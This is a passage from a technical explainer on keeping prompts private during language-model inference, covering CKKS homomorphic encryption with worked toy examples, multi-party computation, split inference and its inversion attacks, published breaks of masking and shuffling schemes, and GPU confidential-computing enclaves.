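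The host can do the last two steps without knowing s. It adds the pairs, or multiplies both members of a pair by 200, and the hidden values change accordingly. The results are slightly off (4.69 instead of 4.7, and 6.42 instead of 6.4) because these operations also add or multiply the errors. CKKS treats this noise like rounding error in decimal arithmetic. The noise also protects the key, because without it anyone who knew the value in one ciphertext could solve for s.

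A key of 7 is easy to guess, so in practice a, b and s are polynomials with 65,536 coefficients. *Cachemir* (2026) uses that size with a 1,763-bit modulus (about 531 decimal digits) for 128-bit security, meaning the best known attacks need around 2¹²⁸ steps.

Polynomials this long let one ciphertext in *Cachemir* hold 32,768 numbers in separate slots. Addition and multiplication act on every slot at once, and a third operation, rotation, shifts all the values by a chosen number of slots. The Llama models used in most of this research represent each token as 4,096 numbers, so a 128-token prompt fills 16 ciphertexts.

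Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder than multiplying one by a known number. The product of (a₁s + b₁) and (a₂s + b₂) contains a term in s², so it no longer fits the two-part format. The host converts it back with an evaluation key, which is encrypted key material that the customer supplies in advance. Rotation needs the same conversion, called key switching, which is among the most compute-intensive operations in the scheme.

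### Running out of room, and bootstrapping

Multiplication also uses up the modulus. In the toy example, the scaling factor went from 100 to 10,000 because both the value and the weight carried a factor of 100. The host corrects this by dividing both the ciphertext and the modulus by 100. The ciphertext becomes (4,714, 7,644) with a modulus of 10,000, and it decrypts to 642, or 6.42.

Another multiplication by 2 would give 642 × 200 = 128,400, which is larger than 10,000, so the remainder would wrap round and destroy the value. A real modulus allows more multiplications in a row, called levels, but a model with dozens of layers soon uses them up.

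Bootstrapping raises the modulus again so that the host can keep computing. For the shrunken ciphertext, a × s + b is 40,642 before taking the remainder, which is the wanted 642 plus four times the modulus of 10,000. If the host just declared the modulus to be 1,000,000 again, the customer would decrypt 40,642. The host has to remove the 40,000 without knowing how many multiples of 10,000 there are. It uses a sine wave that repeats every 10,000, so 40,642 and 642 give the same result. A sine wave is almost a straight line near zero, so the result is nearly proportional to the wanted value when that value is small compared with 10,000.

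The host can't compute a sine directly on a ciphertext, so it evaluates a polynomial that approximates the sine. This takes several multiplications, so bootstrapping uses up part of the room it creates for further multiplications. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports times for one bootstrap ranging, on the systems tested, from 11.5 milliseconds on eight H100 data-centre cards to 33.5 milliseconds on a consumer RTX 4090. A single pass through a language model needs a great many bootstraps.

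### An encrypted matrix product by hand

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. Suppose the host knows this matrix and holds an encrypted vector containing (2, 5, 1):

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |

The ordinary method multiplies each row by the vector and adds the results, giving (12, 13, 17). This works poorly in CKKS because adding values in different slots requires rotations for every row. The host instead reads the matrix along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edge, and rotates the vector to match each diagonal.

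| Weights on the diagonal | Encrypted vector | Product in each slot |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 5 | 2, 5, 1 (not rotated) | 4, 5, 5 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 5, 1, 2 (rotated by one) | 5, 0, 2 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 1, 2, 5 (rotated by two) | 3, 8, 10 |
| Sum | | 12, 13, 17 |

The host sees only the weights. It performs three multiplications by known numbers, two rotations and two additions. This uses just one level because the multiplications don't depend on each other.

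A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would need 4,095 rotations this way. A common shortcut makes 63 copies of the vector, rotated by 1 to 63 slots, and reuses them in 64 groups, with the weights shifted to match. It then rotates each group's total into place, for a total of 126 rotations.

### Where the time goes in a transformer layer

Llama is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 32 layers in the versions discussed here. The customer's gateway turns the text into lists of numbers before encrypting anything. Each layer then does the following:

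| Step | What it does | Difficulty under encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides each token's numbers by their typical size | Needs an inverse square root |
| Queries, keys and values | Multiplies by known weights | One ciphertext, so cheap per operation |
| Attention scores | Multiplies queries by keys to see which tokens matter to each other | Two ciphertexts |
| Softmax | Turns the scores into proportions that add up to one | Needs exponentials and division |
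| Weighted sum | Multiplies the proportions by the values | Two ciphertexts |
| Feed-forward network | Multiplies by known weights, with a curve called SiLU in between | Cheap per operation, plus the curve |

Even fast operations take a long time when there are enough of them. The feed-forward network in one layer of Llama-3-8B has about 176 million weights. *MOAI* (2026) reports that multiplying by them took 18.2 seconds per layer, compared with 3.4 seconds for three bootstraps and 1.6 seconds for the attention heads.

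Better methods change how much time each step takes. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) arranges the numbers so that fast, ordinary matrix software can handle the known weights. In that system, attention took 1.49 of the 2.65 seconds that a Llama-3-8B layer needed to process the prompt, and the feed-forward network took 0.63. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies another overlooked source of delay, converting the weights into the polynomial form that CKKS requires. A layout that reuses the converted weights, along with other savings, cut the time for a 128-token prompt on one H100 from 1,652 to 366 seconds.

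Some systems, including *MOAI*, pack several requests into the same ciphertexts and publish the average time per request. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) points out that this requires several users to share one key, or one user to submit many requests together. A law firm requesting a single letter may therefore wait longer than the published average.

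### Polynomials and the trouble with large values

CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate, so every other function has to become a polynomial or a repeated formula. An exponential can be built from the approximation

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ)

With k = 7, the host divides x by 128, adds 1 and squares the result seven times. For x = 1 this gives 2.708, close to the true value of 2.718, but the squarings have to be done one after another.

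Division uses Newton's method, which improves a guess y for 1/a by replacing it with y × (2 − a × y). Starting from a guess of 0.2 for 1/4, the method gives 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.2499994. Each round takes two multiplications, one after the other.

A single polynomial can also approximate the whole curve. A polynomial of degree d uses about log₂(d + 1) levels, and the number of multiplications between ciphertexts grows with the square root of d. The softmax by Park and colleagues uses a polynomial of degree 15 for the exponential, which takes four levels, and one of degree 128 for an inverse square root, which takes eight.

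A polynomial approximates its target function only over a chosen interval. Fan and colleagues give a standard bound in which the degree needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the interval's width. Smooth functions can need a lower degree than the bound gives, but they still need a higher degree over a wider interval. Language models produce a few values far larger than the rest, called outliers. In Llama-2-7B, Park and colleagues found inputs to the normalisation step as large as 2,244. Because the host can't see which slot holds an outlier, it must evaluate a high-degree polynomial that covers the wide interval for every slot. Bootstrapping also loses precision quickly when values fall outside its expected range of −1 to 1.

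Many of these outliers appear when the model first processes certain special tokens. Park and colleagues put a few of these tokens in front of every prompt and compute their effect in advance, which is safe because the tokens contain no customer data. This alone reduced the largest normalisation input from 2,244 to 7.65.

Other outliers sit in particular positions of each token's list. A different kind of rotation, which multiplies the list by a fixed matrix instead of shifting slots, spreads them out. For example, one such matrix turns (1, 1, 1, 9) into (6, −4, −4, 4). The squares add up to 84 in both cases, so nothing is lost, but the largest entry drops from 9 to 6. The model's owner can build the rotation and its reversal into the weights beforehand, so this doesn't lengthen the encrypted calculation. With both remedies, the largest output of one feed-forward step fell from 311 to 1.9.

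The approximations have little effect on the model's performance on ordinary text. In a simulation without encryption, Park and colleagues found that errors of 2⁻¹² left the models' text-prediction scores unchanged to two decimal places. Errors of 2⁻⁹ made Llama-3-8B measurably worse.

The remaining risk is that an unusual prompt produces values outside the intervals, which were measured on sample texts. A polynomial can be very inaccurate outside its interval. For example, the leading term of a degree-15 polynomial becomes 32,768 times larger when its input doubles. Fan and colleagues compared two large text collections and found no general difference in range, but some layers did deviate, so they add safety margins.

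### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, which contains 128,256 tokens in Llama 3. The host could return the encrypted scores and let the customer choose the next token, but then the customer has to take part after every token. The scores also give the customer detailed information about the model, which a provider may not want to reveal. If the host chooses the token, it has to compare encrypted numbers, and comparison is another function that CKKS lacks.

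*Hyperion* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made this step fast with inverse transform sampling. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The method draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.62, and picks the first token whose running total exceeds it, here the second. Computing the running totals takes only a few rotations, and the host can compare them all with the random number at once because they sit in slots. Hyperion took 0.14 seconds on a graphics processor to choose a token from a vocabulary of 32,000, about 100 times faster than earlier work. Token choice is therefore no longer the bottleneck, at least for vocabularies of that size.

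The chosen token is still encrypted when the next pass begins, so the host must also look up that token's list of numbers without knowing which token it is. In their 2026 tutorial, Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi still described end-to-end private text generation as an open challenge.

### How long a 500-token answer takes

The January 2026 system by Park and colleagues accepts up to 4,096 input tokens, but only the last 128 are encrypted. Because a token in a Llama model depends only on the tokens before it, the host can process an unencrypted opening at normal speed and switch to encrypted computation where the secret part begins. Everything from that point on stays encrypted, including the answer. A law firm could send the text of a statute unencrypted, followed by the client's encrypted letter. The host would still read the statute, which may suggest what the client's problem is.

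In slides on the same work, Park and colleagues report much faster results on newer consumer cards. The third system in the table is Bel-0, from Belfort, a company that grew out of the cryptography lab COSIC. De Poorter (2026) announced it on 30 November in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*.

| System | Hardware | Encrypted input | First token | Each later token | 500-token answer |
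|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Eight RTX 4090 | Last 128 of up to 4,096 tokens | 85 s | 33 s | 4 h 36 min |
| Llama-2-7B, slides by Park and colleagues | Eight RTX 5090 | 128 tokens | 15 s | 1 s | 8 min 34 s |
| Bel-0 (Llama 3.1 8B), November 2026 | Eight B200 | Up to 128 tokens | Up to 5 s | 0.5 to 0.6 s | 4 to 5 min |

The January figures are somewhat optimistic, because Park and colleagues timed one layer, multiplied the result by 32 and left out the time taken to choose each token. De Poorter, who runs Belfort, says Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. That is true of the prototype in the January paper but not of the one in the slides, which report one token per second on consumer cards.

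Prompt processing has also become faster. Software by You et al. works out how to divide the encrypted calculation among several graphics cards. It processes 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and in 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards.

### Bel-0 and its shared key

Anyone can use Bel-0, but its *Encrypted chat* page tells visitors not to submit real sensitive data. Belfort's *Current limitations* explains that all users of the preview share one secret key, and that Belfort has published the seed, the number used to generate that key. Anyone who obtains a preview ciphertext can decrypt it, so the encryption currently demonstrates the method but does not protect users' data.

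Belfort chose a shared key because the host needs a separate set of evaluation keys for every secret key, and each set is about 45 GB. A customer with an individual key would have to upload its set once, which takes an hour at 100 megabits per second. Testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, so the obstacle is storage and convenience. A prompt with a streamed 100-token answer produces only about 1.4 MB of traffic.

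The preview has other limits. Prompt and answer together may not exceed 513 tokens, so a full 500-token answer leaves only 13 for the question. The shortened version of Daniel Marsh's letter would fit easily, with real names, but Bel-0 keeps no history, so he could not reply to the model's draft in the same conversation. The preview also serves only one user at a time. Belfort estimates that several users sharing a B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about 18 cents for a 500-token answer, and plans to offer sharing in 2027.

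Computing on encrypted prompts works best when the answers are short. If the firm sorted 1,000 brief messages by topic at five seconds each, the work would take about 83 minutes, which is acceptable for an overnight job.

### Splitting the secret among several parties

Multi-party computation protects the prompt by dividing it among several parties instead of relying on one party to compute on ciphertexts. In its simplest form, the customer splits every number into random-looking shares and gives them to different parties. For example, to split the secret number 6 using arithmetic modulo 100, the customer picks a random number, 81, for party A and gives party B 25, because 81 + 25 = 106, which is 6 modulo 100. Either share alone could come from any secret number from 0 to 99.

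The parties can multiply the secret by a known weight of 3 without communicating. A computes 243, which is 43 modulo 100, and B computes 75. Their results add up to 118, which is 18 modulo 100. Adding two secrets also requires no communication.

Multiplying two secrets takes preparation. Suppose the parties also hold shares of 7, and want shares of 6 × 7. Beforehand, somebody has given them shares of two random numbers, here 2 and 3, and of their product, 6. (This can be a trusted helper or a separate cryptographic protocol.)

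| | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 6 | 81 | 25 |
| Second secret | 7 | 40 | 67 |
| First random number | 2 | 55 | 47 |
| Second random number | 3 | 18 | 85 |
| Product of the random numbers | 6 | 70 | 36 |

The parties subtract the random numbers from the secrets and tell each other the results, which are 6 − 2 = 4 and 7 − 3 = 4. These results reveal nothing about the secrets, because nobody knows the random numbers. Each party then adds 4 times its share of each random number to its share of the prepared product, and A also adds 4 × 4. A gets 378 and B gets 564, which leave remainders of 78 and 64 when divided by 100. The remainders add up to 142, which leaves 42, the product of 6 and 7.

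This works because neither party sees the other's shares. If A and B combine their shares, or one intruder breaks into both, the whole prompt is exposed. Choosing two companies reduces the risk only if they are really separate, and two hosts that rent machines from the same cloud provider may not be. Dragos found intrusions at three different hosts, so a customer can't take that separation for granted. A common way to avoid relying on it is for the customer to be one of the two parties, but the gateway must then stay connected and compute throughout.

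Each multiplication of secret values requires the parties to exchange messages, and functions such as softmax need more elaborate exchanges. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) describes two common tools: garbled circuits, in which one party evaluates a scrambled logic circuit that the other prepared, and oblivious transfer, in which one party receives one of several messages without the sender learning which one.

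Both the volume of data and the number of exchanges slow inference. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and for a 128-token prompt each head multiplies two pairs of 128-by-128 matrices. At eight bytes per number, the method above makes each party send about 540 MB for these products, not counting the softmax. If each layer needed 50 exchanges of 20 milliseconds each, the exchanges would take 32 seconds per token regardless of processor speed.

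Measured speeds are low as a result. PUMA, one of the systems that Fan and colleagues review, needs about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, or about 42 hours for 500 tokens. A two-party system presented in 2025 took about eight minutes per token on ordinary processors, even after a large cut in traffic. Both ran on far cheaper hardware than Bel-0, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but adding graphics cards doesn't reduce the messages the parties must exchange.

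Hybrid designs use homomorphic encryption for computations involving the known weights and interactive protocols for the rest, which lets them avoid bootstrapping. *FESC* (2026) applies this approach to state-space models, an alternative to transformers, and is intended for long texts.

### Small models, visible weights and unproved answers

None of the 20 systems that Al Badawi and colleagues reviewed had more than 8 billion parameters, and Bel-0 is also that size. A model that small runs on a single good graphics card. A firm that can download Llama and buy the card gets the same answers faster by running the model in its office, and no host sees anything. Encrypted inference becomes worthwhile when the model is too large for the customer's machines or its owner won't release it, but nobody has yet run such a model on encrypted data. Belfort is aiming for 27 and then 70 billion parameters,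 and hopes that dedicated hardware will make encrypted inference cheaper than in-house machines by 2029, though this is a vendor's forecast. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) also treats homomorphic encryption as the long-term destination and protected hardware as the practical choice for now.

The provider has to cooperate, because a customer can't send CKKS ciphertexts to an ordinary AI service. A provider can keep its model's weights on its own machines, but the weights aren't encrypted, so a provider that rents machines exposes them to the company it rents from. Encrypting the weights as well would replace each multiplication between a ciphertext and an unencrypted weight with a slower one between two ciphertexts. Secret sharing is better suited to hiding the weights, since the provider can split them just as the customer splits the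 prompt.

Encryption also doesn't show that the host did the right calculation. A malicious host could run a smaller model on the encrypted prompt and return a valid ciphertext, and Bel-0 offers no proof that this hasn't happened. Verifying the calculation is a separate problem with its own methods. Fan and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious host and don't address side channels. The host still learns when a request arrived, how large it was and, if the answer is streamed, how long the answer is.

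### The attack on shared decryptions

Even an honest-but-curious host can break CKKS if the customer sends decrypted results back. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio published the attack in 2021, and the toy example is enough to show it. Suppose the host returns the ciphertext (412,357, 113,822), and the customer decrypts it and reports the result, 321. The host now knows everything in the decryption formula except the key:

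412,357 × s + 113,822 = 321 (mod 1,000,000)

The only solution below a million is s = 7. Normally the unknown error would prevent solving for s, but the decrypted number includes the error, so the equation is exact. With the polynomials used in practice, one sufficiently precise result can provide as many equations as there are unknowns. The host can then decrypt every request encrypted under that key, including old ones it has stored.

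A customer might share such a number innocently, for instance by attaching a raw risk score to a bug report or feeding it into another service on the same host. Sharing ordinary text is much safer, because rounding a decrypted value to a whole token number removes the error that the attack depends on. If the numbers themselves must leave the firm, the gateway can round them heavily or add fresh random noise much larger than the original error. It should also avoid telling the host why it rejected an answer, since a malicious host can learn from the reaction. If a precise result gets out, the firm needs a new secret key, which with a system like Bel-0 means uploading another 45 GB.

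## Sending scrambled or partly processed prompts

Encrypted inference still takes minutes to produce a 500-token answer from a small model. Several faster methods hide the text less thoroughly but let ordinary graphics processors run closer to their normal speed. The customer can run the first layers of the model and send activations instead of words, scramble those activations, or have a small piece of protected hardware add random numbers to them before the host's graphics processor sees them. Nearly all of these methods require the host to adapt its systems, so a customer can't use them with an ordinary AI service. Researchers have broken several of the designs, often because part of the secret stayed the same from one request to the next.

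### Running the first layers locally

In split inference, the customer's machine runs the first few layers of the model and the host runs most of the rest. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes an implementation for Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. The customer's graphics card converts the text into lists of numbers, runs the first two layers and sends the resulting activations to the host, about 8 KB per token. The host runs the middle 28 layers and returns the result. The customer's card then runs the last two layers and picks the next token, so no readable text passes between the customer and the host.

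Every step requires a round trip to the host, so speed depends largely on the network. With a round trip of about 80 milliseconds, the system produced roughly nine tokens per second, or a 500-token answer in just under a minute. The same local card could run all of Mistral 7B at 39 tokens per second, so splitting makes sense only for models too large for the customer's machine. Cunningham estimates eight or nine tokens per second for a model with 70 billion parameters.

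An inversion attack can turn the activations back into text, even though they look meaningless. Cunningham trained a small neural network on about 880 pairs of activations and tokens, then used it to predict the token that produced each new activation.

| Layers run locally before sending | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 44.3% |
| 6 | 44.8% |
| 8 | 34.8% |

The test set had only 221 tokens and results varied by about 10% between runs, so the small rise at six layers is not meaningful. The true risk is probably higher than measured, because the attacking network had little training data and processed each token separately. The answer is also exposed, because only two layers separate the host's output from the final words.

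### When the host knows the local layers

Cunningham assumes that the host doesn't have the weights of the customer's layers. But if the customer uses a published model unchanged, the host can download them. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested what a host can do with those weights. Their attack starts with random input lists, runs them through a copy of the customer's layers and compares the result with the activations that the customer sent. It adjusts the lists 2,000 times to bring the result closer to those activations, then replaces each list with the nearest token in the vocabulary.

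This works because different prompts almost always produce different activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues had proved. An input that reproduces the activations exactly is therefore almost certainly the prompt. Across ten models, Fan, Wang and colleagues recovered between 92% and nearly 100% of the prompt tokens, including those in patients' questions to doctors. The attack also worked on activations with ordinary random noise added.

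How much leaks depends on the text. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) ran one attack on activations from the sixth layer of GPT-2, a small, old model. The attack recovered every token of clinical notes written from templates, but only 65% of computer code and 63% of Wikipedia text. A law firm's standard letters are more like the clinical notes. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, recovered more than 90% of the text in most settings and found that early layers leak more than later ones.

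Running more layers locally therefore helps, but not enough to protect a confidential letter. Cunningham suggests retraining the local layers privately so that the host can't copy them, but has not tested this. A host that obtained enough matching pairs of text and activations could still train an attack on them.

### Shuffled and rotated activations

The customer can also scramble the activations without disturbing the host's calculation. The matrix from the encrypted example, with rows (2, 1, 3), (4, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 5), turns (2, 5, 1) into (12, 13, 17). If the customer sends the numbers in the order (5, 1, 2), and the columns of the host's matrix are reordered the same way, the result is still (12, 13, 17). Rotation works similarly, but it mixes the numbers instead of reordering them. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses secret rotations and preserves the model's exact calculation, but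 offers no formal cryptographic guarantee.

Designers often defend shuffling by counting the possible orders. *PermLLM* (2024) notes that 32 items can be arranged in more than 2¹¹⁷ orders, too many to try one by one, but acknowledges that the system is not provably secure in the strict sense.

An attacker may not need to try every possible shuffle. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke KV-Cloak, a scheme that protects stored key-value caches. It mixes the cached numbers with secret matrices, shuffles the rows of each block and adds a marker to one row so that the owner can undo the shuffle. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible orders. But when Yi and colleagues sent a prompt that repeated a single token, every row was identical except for the marker, so shuffling a 16-token block could produce only 16 results. Subtracting one result from another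 cancelled the repeated token and exposed the marker and one of the secret matrices. They could then calculate the other matrix because they knew which token they had sent.

KV-Cloak uses a new shuffle for each block but reuses its matrices, so the same solution also worked on other users' blocks. On 3,000 real prompts, the attack recovered essentially all the tokens in each block, but not their order. A language model then arranged the tokens from a sample of 602 prompts into text that scored 0.947 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals.

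The attacker must be able to read the stored cache and send prompts under the same secrets as the victim. A host's operator may well be able to do both. Changing the secrets stops the attacker from applying the solution to later requests. Yi and colleagues found that the number of possible results collapses in the same way in *PermLLM* and one other scheme. Belikov (2026) also warns in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* that attackers can break fixed shuffles by comparing many runs, so GELO uses a new secret transformation for every batch.

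### Adding a mask and subtracting it again

A mask is a list of random numbers that the customer adds to the secret activations. Suppose x is the list of activations, m is the mask and W is the host's matrix of weights. The customer sends x + m, and the host returns W(x + m), which equals Wx + Wm. The customer then subtracts Wm to get Wx, the result it wanted.

Here is the same matrix again, keeping only the remainder after division by 100:

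| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Secret activations, x | 2, 5, 1 |
| Random mask, m | 40, 7, 93 |
| Sent to the host, x + m | 42, 12, 94 |
| Returned by the host, W(x + m) | 78, 80, 36 |
| Customer's correction, Wm | 66, 67, 19 |
| Result after subtraction, Wx | 12, 13, 17 |

If every mask value from 0 to 99 is equally likely, the numbers 42, 12 and 94 could stand for any three secrets, so the host learns nothing from them, however powerful its computers are.

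This protection disappears if the customer reuses the mask. Suppose the next secret list is (3, 5, 4), so the customer sends (43, 12, 97). The host subtracts the first message from the second and gets (1, 0, 3), which is the difference between the two secret lists. If the host already knows one of the lists, perhaps because every request opens with the same instruction, it can work out the mask and recover the other list.

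The trick also works only for linear steps, such as multiplying by a matrix. If the host has to square its input, a secret of 5 with a mask of 7 gives 12² = 144. Subtracting 7² leaves 95 instead of 25, because the result also contains 2 × 5 × 7, which depends on the secret. Normalisation, softmax and the SiLU curve cause a similar problem, so the data has to return to a trusted place for each of them.

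A typical layer has four groups of matrix multiplications with non-linear steps in between. A 32-layer model therefore needs about 128 round trips per token, which would take ten seconds over Cunningham's connection. To avoid this delay, designers put the trusted part beside the graphics processor in an enclave, which is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read.

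### The attack on reused masks

Calculating Wm takes as much work as calculating Wx, so an enclave that did this for every new mask would lose the benefit of the graphics processor. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model took 187 seconds to produce its first token with fresh masks and 3.6 seconds with masks prepared in advance.

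The faster method prepares a small set of base masks, ten in the main tests, along with the correction for each. The enclave creates each new mask by adding together random multiples of the base masks. Every mask looks different, but they all lie in a ten-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space.

For example, suppose every mask is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), and the customer hides (2, 5, 1) by adding ten times that list. The host sees (12, 25, 31). It doubles the first number and subtracts the second, which gives −1. The same calculation on the secret numbers also gives −1, because any multiple of (1, 2, 3) cancels out. The host has learned a fact about the secret without knowing which multiple the customer used.

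Saini and colleagues applied this idea to a simulation of TransLinkGuard, a design that also shuffles the data inside the enclave. They first gave the enclave lists of zeros, so it returned only the masks. Slightly more than ten of these masks revealed all the directions the masks could take. They then sent lists with a single 1 in a different position each time, filtered out the masks and saw where the secret shuffle had moved each 1. The attack recovered one layer's secrets in about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and about 101 minutes for a 405-billion-parameter model. Using more base masks slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

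TransLinkGuard protects a provider's model on a customer's device, so the attacker is the customer, who wants the weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke another design of this type, ArrowCloak, by comparing the disguised weights with those of the public model they came from. By contrast, a host that wants to read prompts already has the weights, and it normally can't feed zeros into a customer's enclave.

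The masks still have the same weakness. Whenever the host knows the text behind a masked activation, it can calculate the original activation and subtract it from the masked one to get the mask. With about ten independent masks, the host could work out the directions of all the others made from the same base set. It could then filter those directions out of every later message and lose only ten of the data's 14,336 dimensions.

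### Resisting known attacks and having a proof

Designers often argue that a scheme is secure by running published attacks on it and reporting how little the attacks recover. This is useful evidence that the scheme resists those attacks, but it doesn't rule out a better one, and a host that stores scrambled prompts can try newer attacks on them later.

A security proof covers every attacker within stated limits, including those using methods nobody has invented yet. Fresh masks in modular arithmetic have such a proof, because what the host sees is equally consistent with every possible secret. A large number of possible shuffles is not a proof, because it only rules out an attacker who tries the orders one at a time. Even then, a proof only applies to a real system that meets the proof's assumptions.

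### AloePri, Talaria and SpliTEE

Three recent designs try to avoid these failures. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AloePri, which disguises the prompt and the model together. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, which combines masks with an enclave. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) also uses an enclave, but adds noise calibrated for differential privacy. All three designs assume an honest-but-curious host.

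| Design | What the customer needs | Measured leakage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AloePri | The model's weights | Under 5% of tokens on a 671-billion-parameter model, 25% on Qwen3-14B | Up to 3.5% lower accuracy on the largest model, almost no slowdown, eight hours of setup |
| Talaria | A trusted enclave at the host | 1.3% of prompt tokens, down from 97.6% | Identical answers, but less sharing of work between customers |
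| SpliTEE | A trusted enclave at the host | No more than an unrelated prompt would reveal, compared with about 80% accuracy without masking | Nearly twice as fast as running everything in the enclave, tested on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters |

With AloePri, the customer secretly replaces each token in the vocabulary with a different one, so that "bank" might become "violin". The customer then rearranges the model's weights to match, and adds noise and secret matrices so that the host can't easily work out the replacements by comparing the weights with the public version. The host runs this disguised model on scrambled prompts and returns scrambled answers, which the customer decodes. Customers with different secrets need separate copies of the model, which is expensive for a model with 671 billion parameters.

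The same token always gets the same replacement, so a host can also analyze how often each replacement appears. When Lin and colleagues gave the attacker other texts from the same medical collection, the correct token was among its top 100 guesses about 17% of the time. They say that AloePri is meant for "constrained attackers" and doesn't offer "ideal-world security guarantees". They prove a differential-privacy bound, but without additional noise in the prompt, their formula gives an ε above ten billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at the recommended setting. That bound is too loose to offer practical protection, so the evidence that AloePri protects prompts comes from the attack tests.

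Talaria's enclave handles the non-linear steps and sends masked data to an ordinary graphics processor for the matrix multiplications. Its masks appear to have the same flaw as the reused ones. During setup, the enclave sends the host a set of base masks, fewer than the number of dimensions in the data, and later builds every mask from them. The host therefore knows from the start which directions to filter out. Huang and colleagues write in their appendix that masks must not lie in a publicly known low-dimensional space for this reason, but their construction breaks that condition. None of the three attacks they ran uses such a filter, so the 1.3% figure doesn't show that Talaria would resist one.

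The earlier system Slalom masks data using remainder arithmetic like the example above, so it has to convert the model's decimal numbers to whole numbers, which reduces accuracy. SpliTEE keeps the decimals, but this limits how much noise it can add. A computer that stores seven digits records 3.14159 + 1,000,000 as 1,000,003, and subtracting the million then leaves only 3. Batan Arachchige and colleagues therefore choose ε so that rounding errors stay too small to harm the answer. Their attack failed even though they designed it using knowledge of how the noise worked. This is encouraging, but the strength of the mathematical guarantee depends on the total ε across everything the host sees.

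Talaria and SpliTEE process the prompt in plaintext inside the enclave, and neither defends against side channels. The masks don't protect the prompt from someone who can read the enclave's memory.

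## Running the model in attested hardware

Talaria and SpliTEE rely on ordinary graphics cards, but NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre cards have a protected mode. The whole model can therefore run in one enclave that covers the processor and the card. The customer's gateway checks a report signed by the hardware, then encrypts the prompt to a key that only the enclave holds. The law firm could send Daniel Marsh's complete letter, with real names, and get an answer within seconds.

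The model still processes the letter in plaintext, so although the firm no longer has to trust the host's staff, it has to trust the chip makers and every program inside the enclave. A flaw in the chips or in any of those programs can expose the letter as completely as an ordinary host would.

### One enclave across two chips

On the processor side, the enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, and the host's control software can normally read its memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by encrypting the memory with keys that stay inside the processor, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext.

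In protected mode, an H100 graphics card, by contrast, keeps data in its own memory as plaintext and relies on hardware barriers to keep the host out. *GPU Confidential Computing*, a blog post about these cards, quotes NVIDIA's explanation that memory in the same package as the chip "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools".

Data travels between the two chips over a connection that the host could tap. When the system starts, the card and its driver inside the virtual machine agree on encryption keys. The processor blocks the card from reading the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver puts an encrypted copy of the data in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The card fetches the copy and decrypts it. Answers return the same way, and the driver also encrypts the commands it sends.

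Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) investigated this link in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by watching the driver and the card communicate. They counted 44 keys protecting the traffic. The message contents were encrypted, but the host could still see timing and some information about the message queues. Much of the card's internal software is proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to check.

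Security engineers call everything that must work for the protection to hold the trusted computing base. For the firm's letter, it includes:

- the processor, the graphics card and their firmware
- the keys with which Intel, AMD and NVIDIA vouch for their chips
- the operating system, driver and inference software inside the virtual machine
- the service that checks the hardware reports, if the firm uses one
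- the firm's own gateway.

The host's administrators, control software, network and disks are outside the trusted computing base. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a prototype meant to exclude the cloud provider too, but their demonstration still required trust in Microsoft's Azure because it used closed-source virtual-machine code. A smaller base leaves less to go wrong, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, recommends starting with an empty software image and adding only the libraries the enclave needs.

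### The checks before the prompt leaves

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that runs on an Intel processor and an H100. (Confident Security's OpenPCC is a separate project.) When the enclave starts, it creates a private key and a matching public key. The private key never leaves the enclave. Intel's Trust Authority, an online service, checks the reports from both chips and signs one token that covers them. A gateway at the host passes the token to the customer's client program but can't decrypt prompts.

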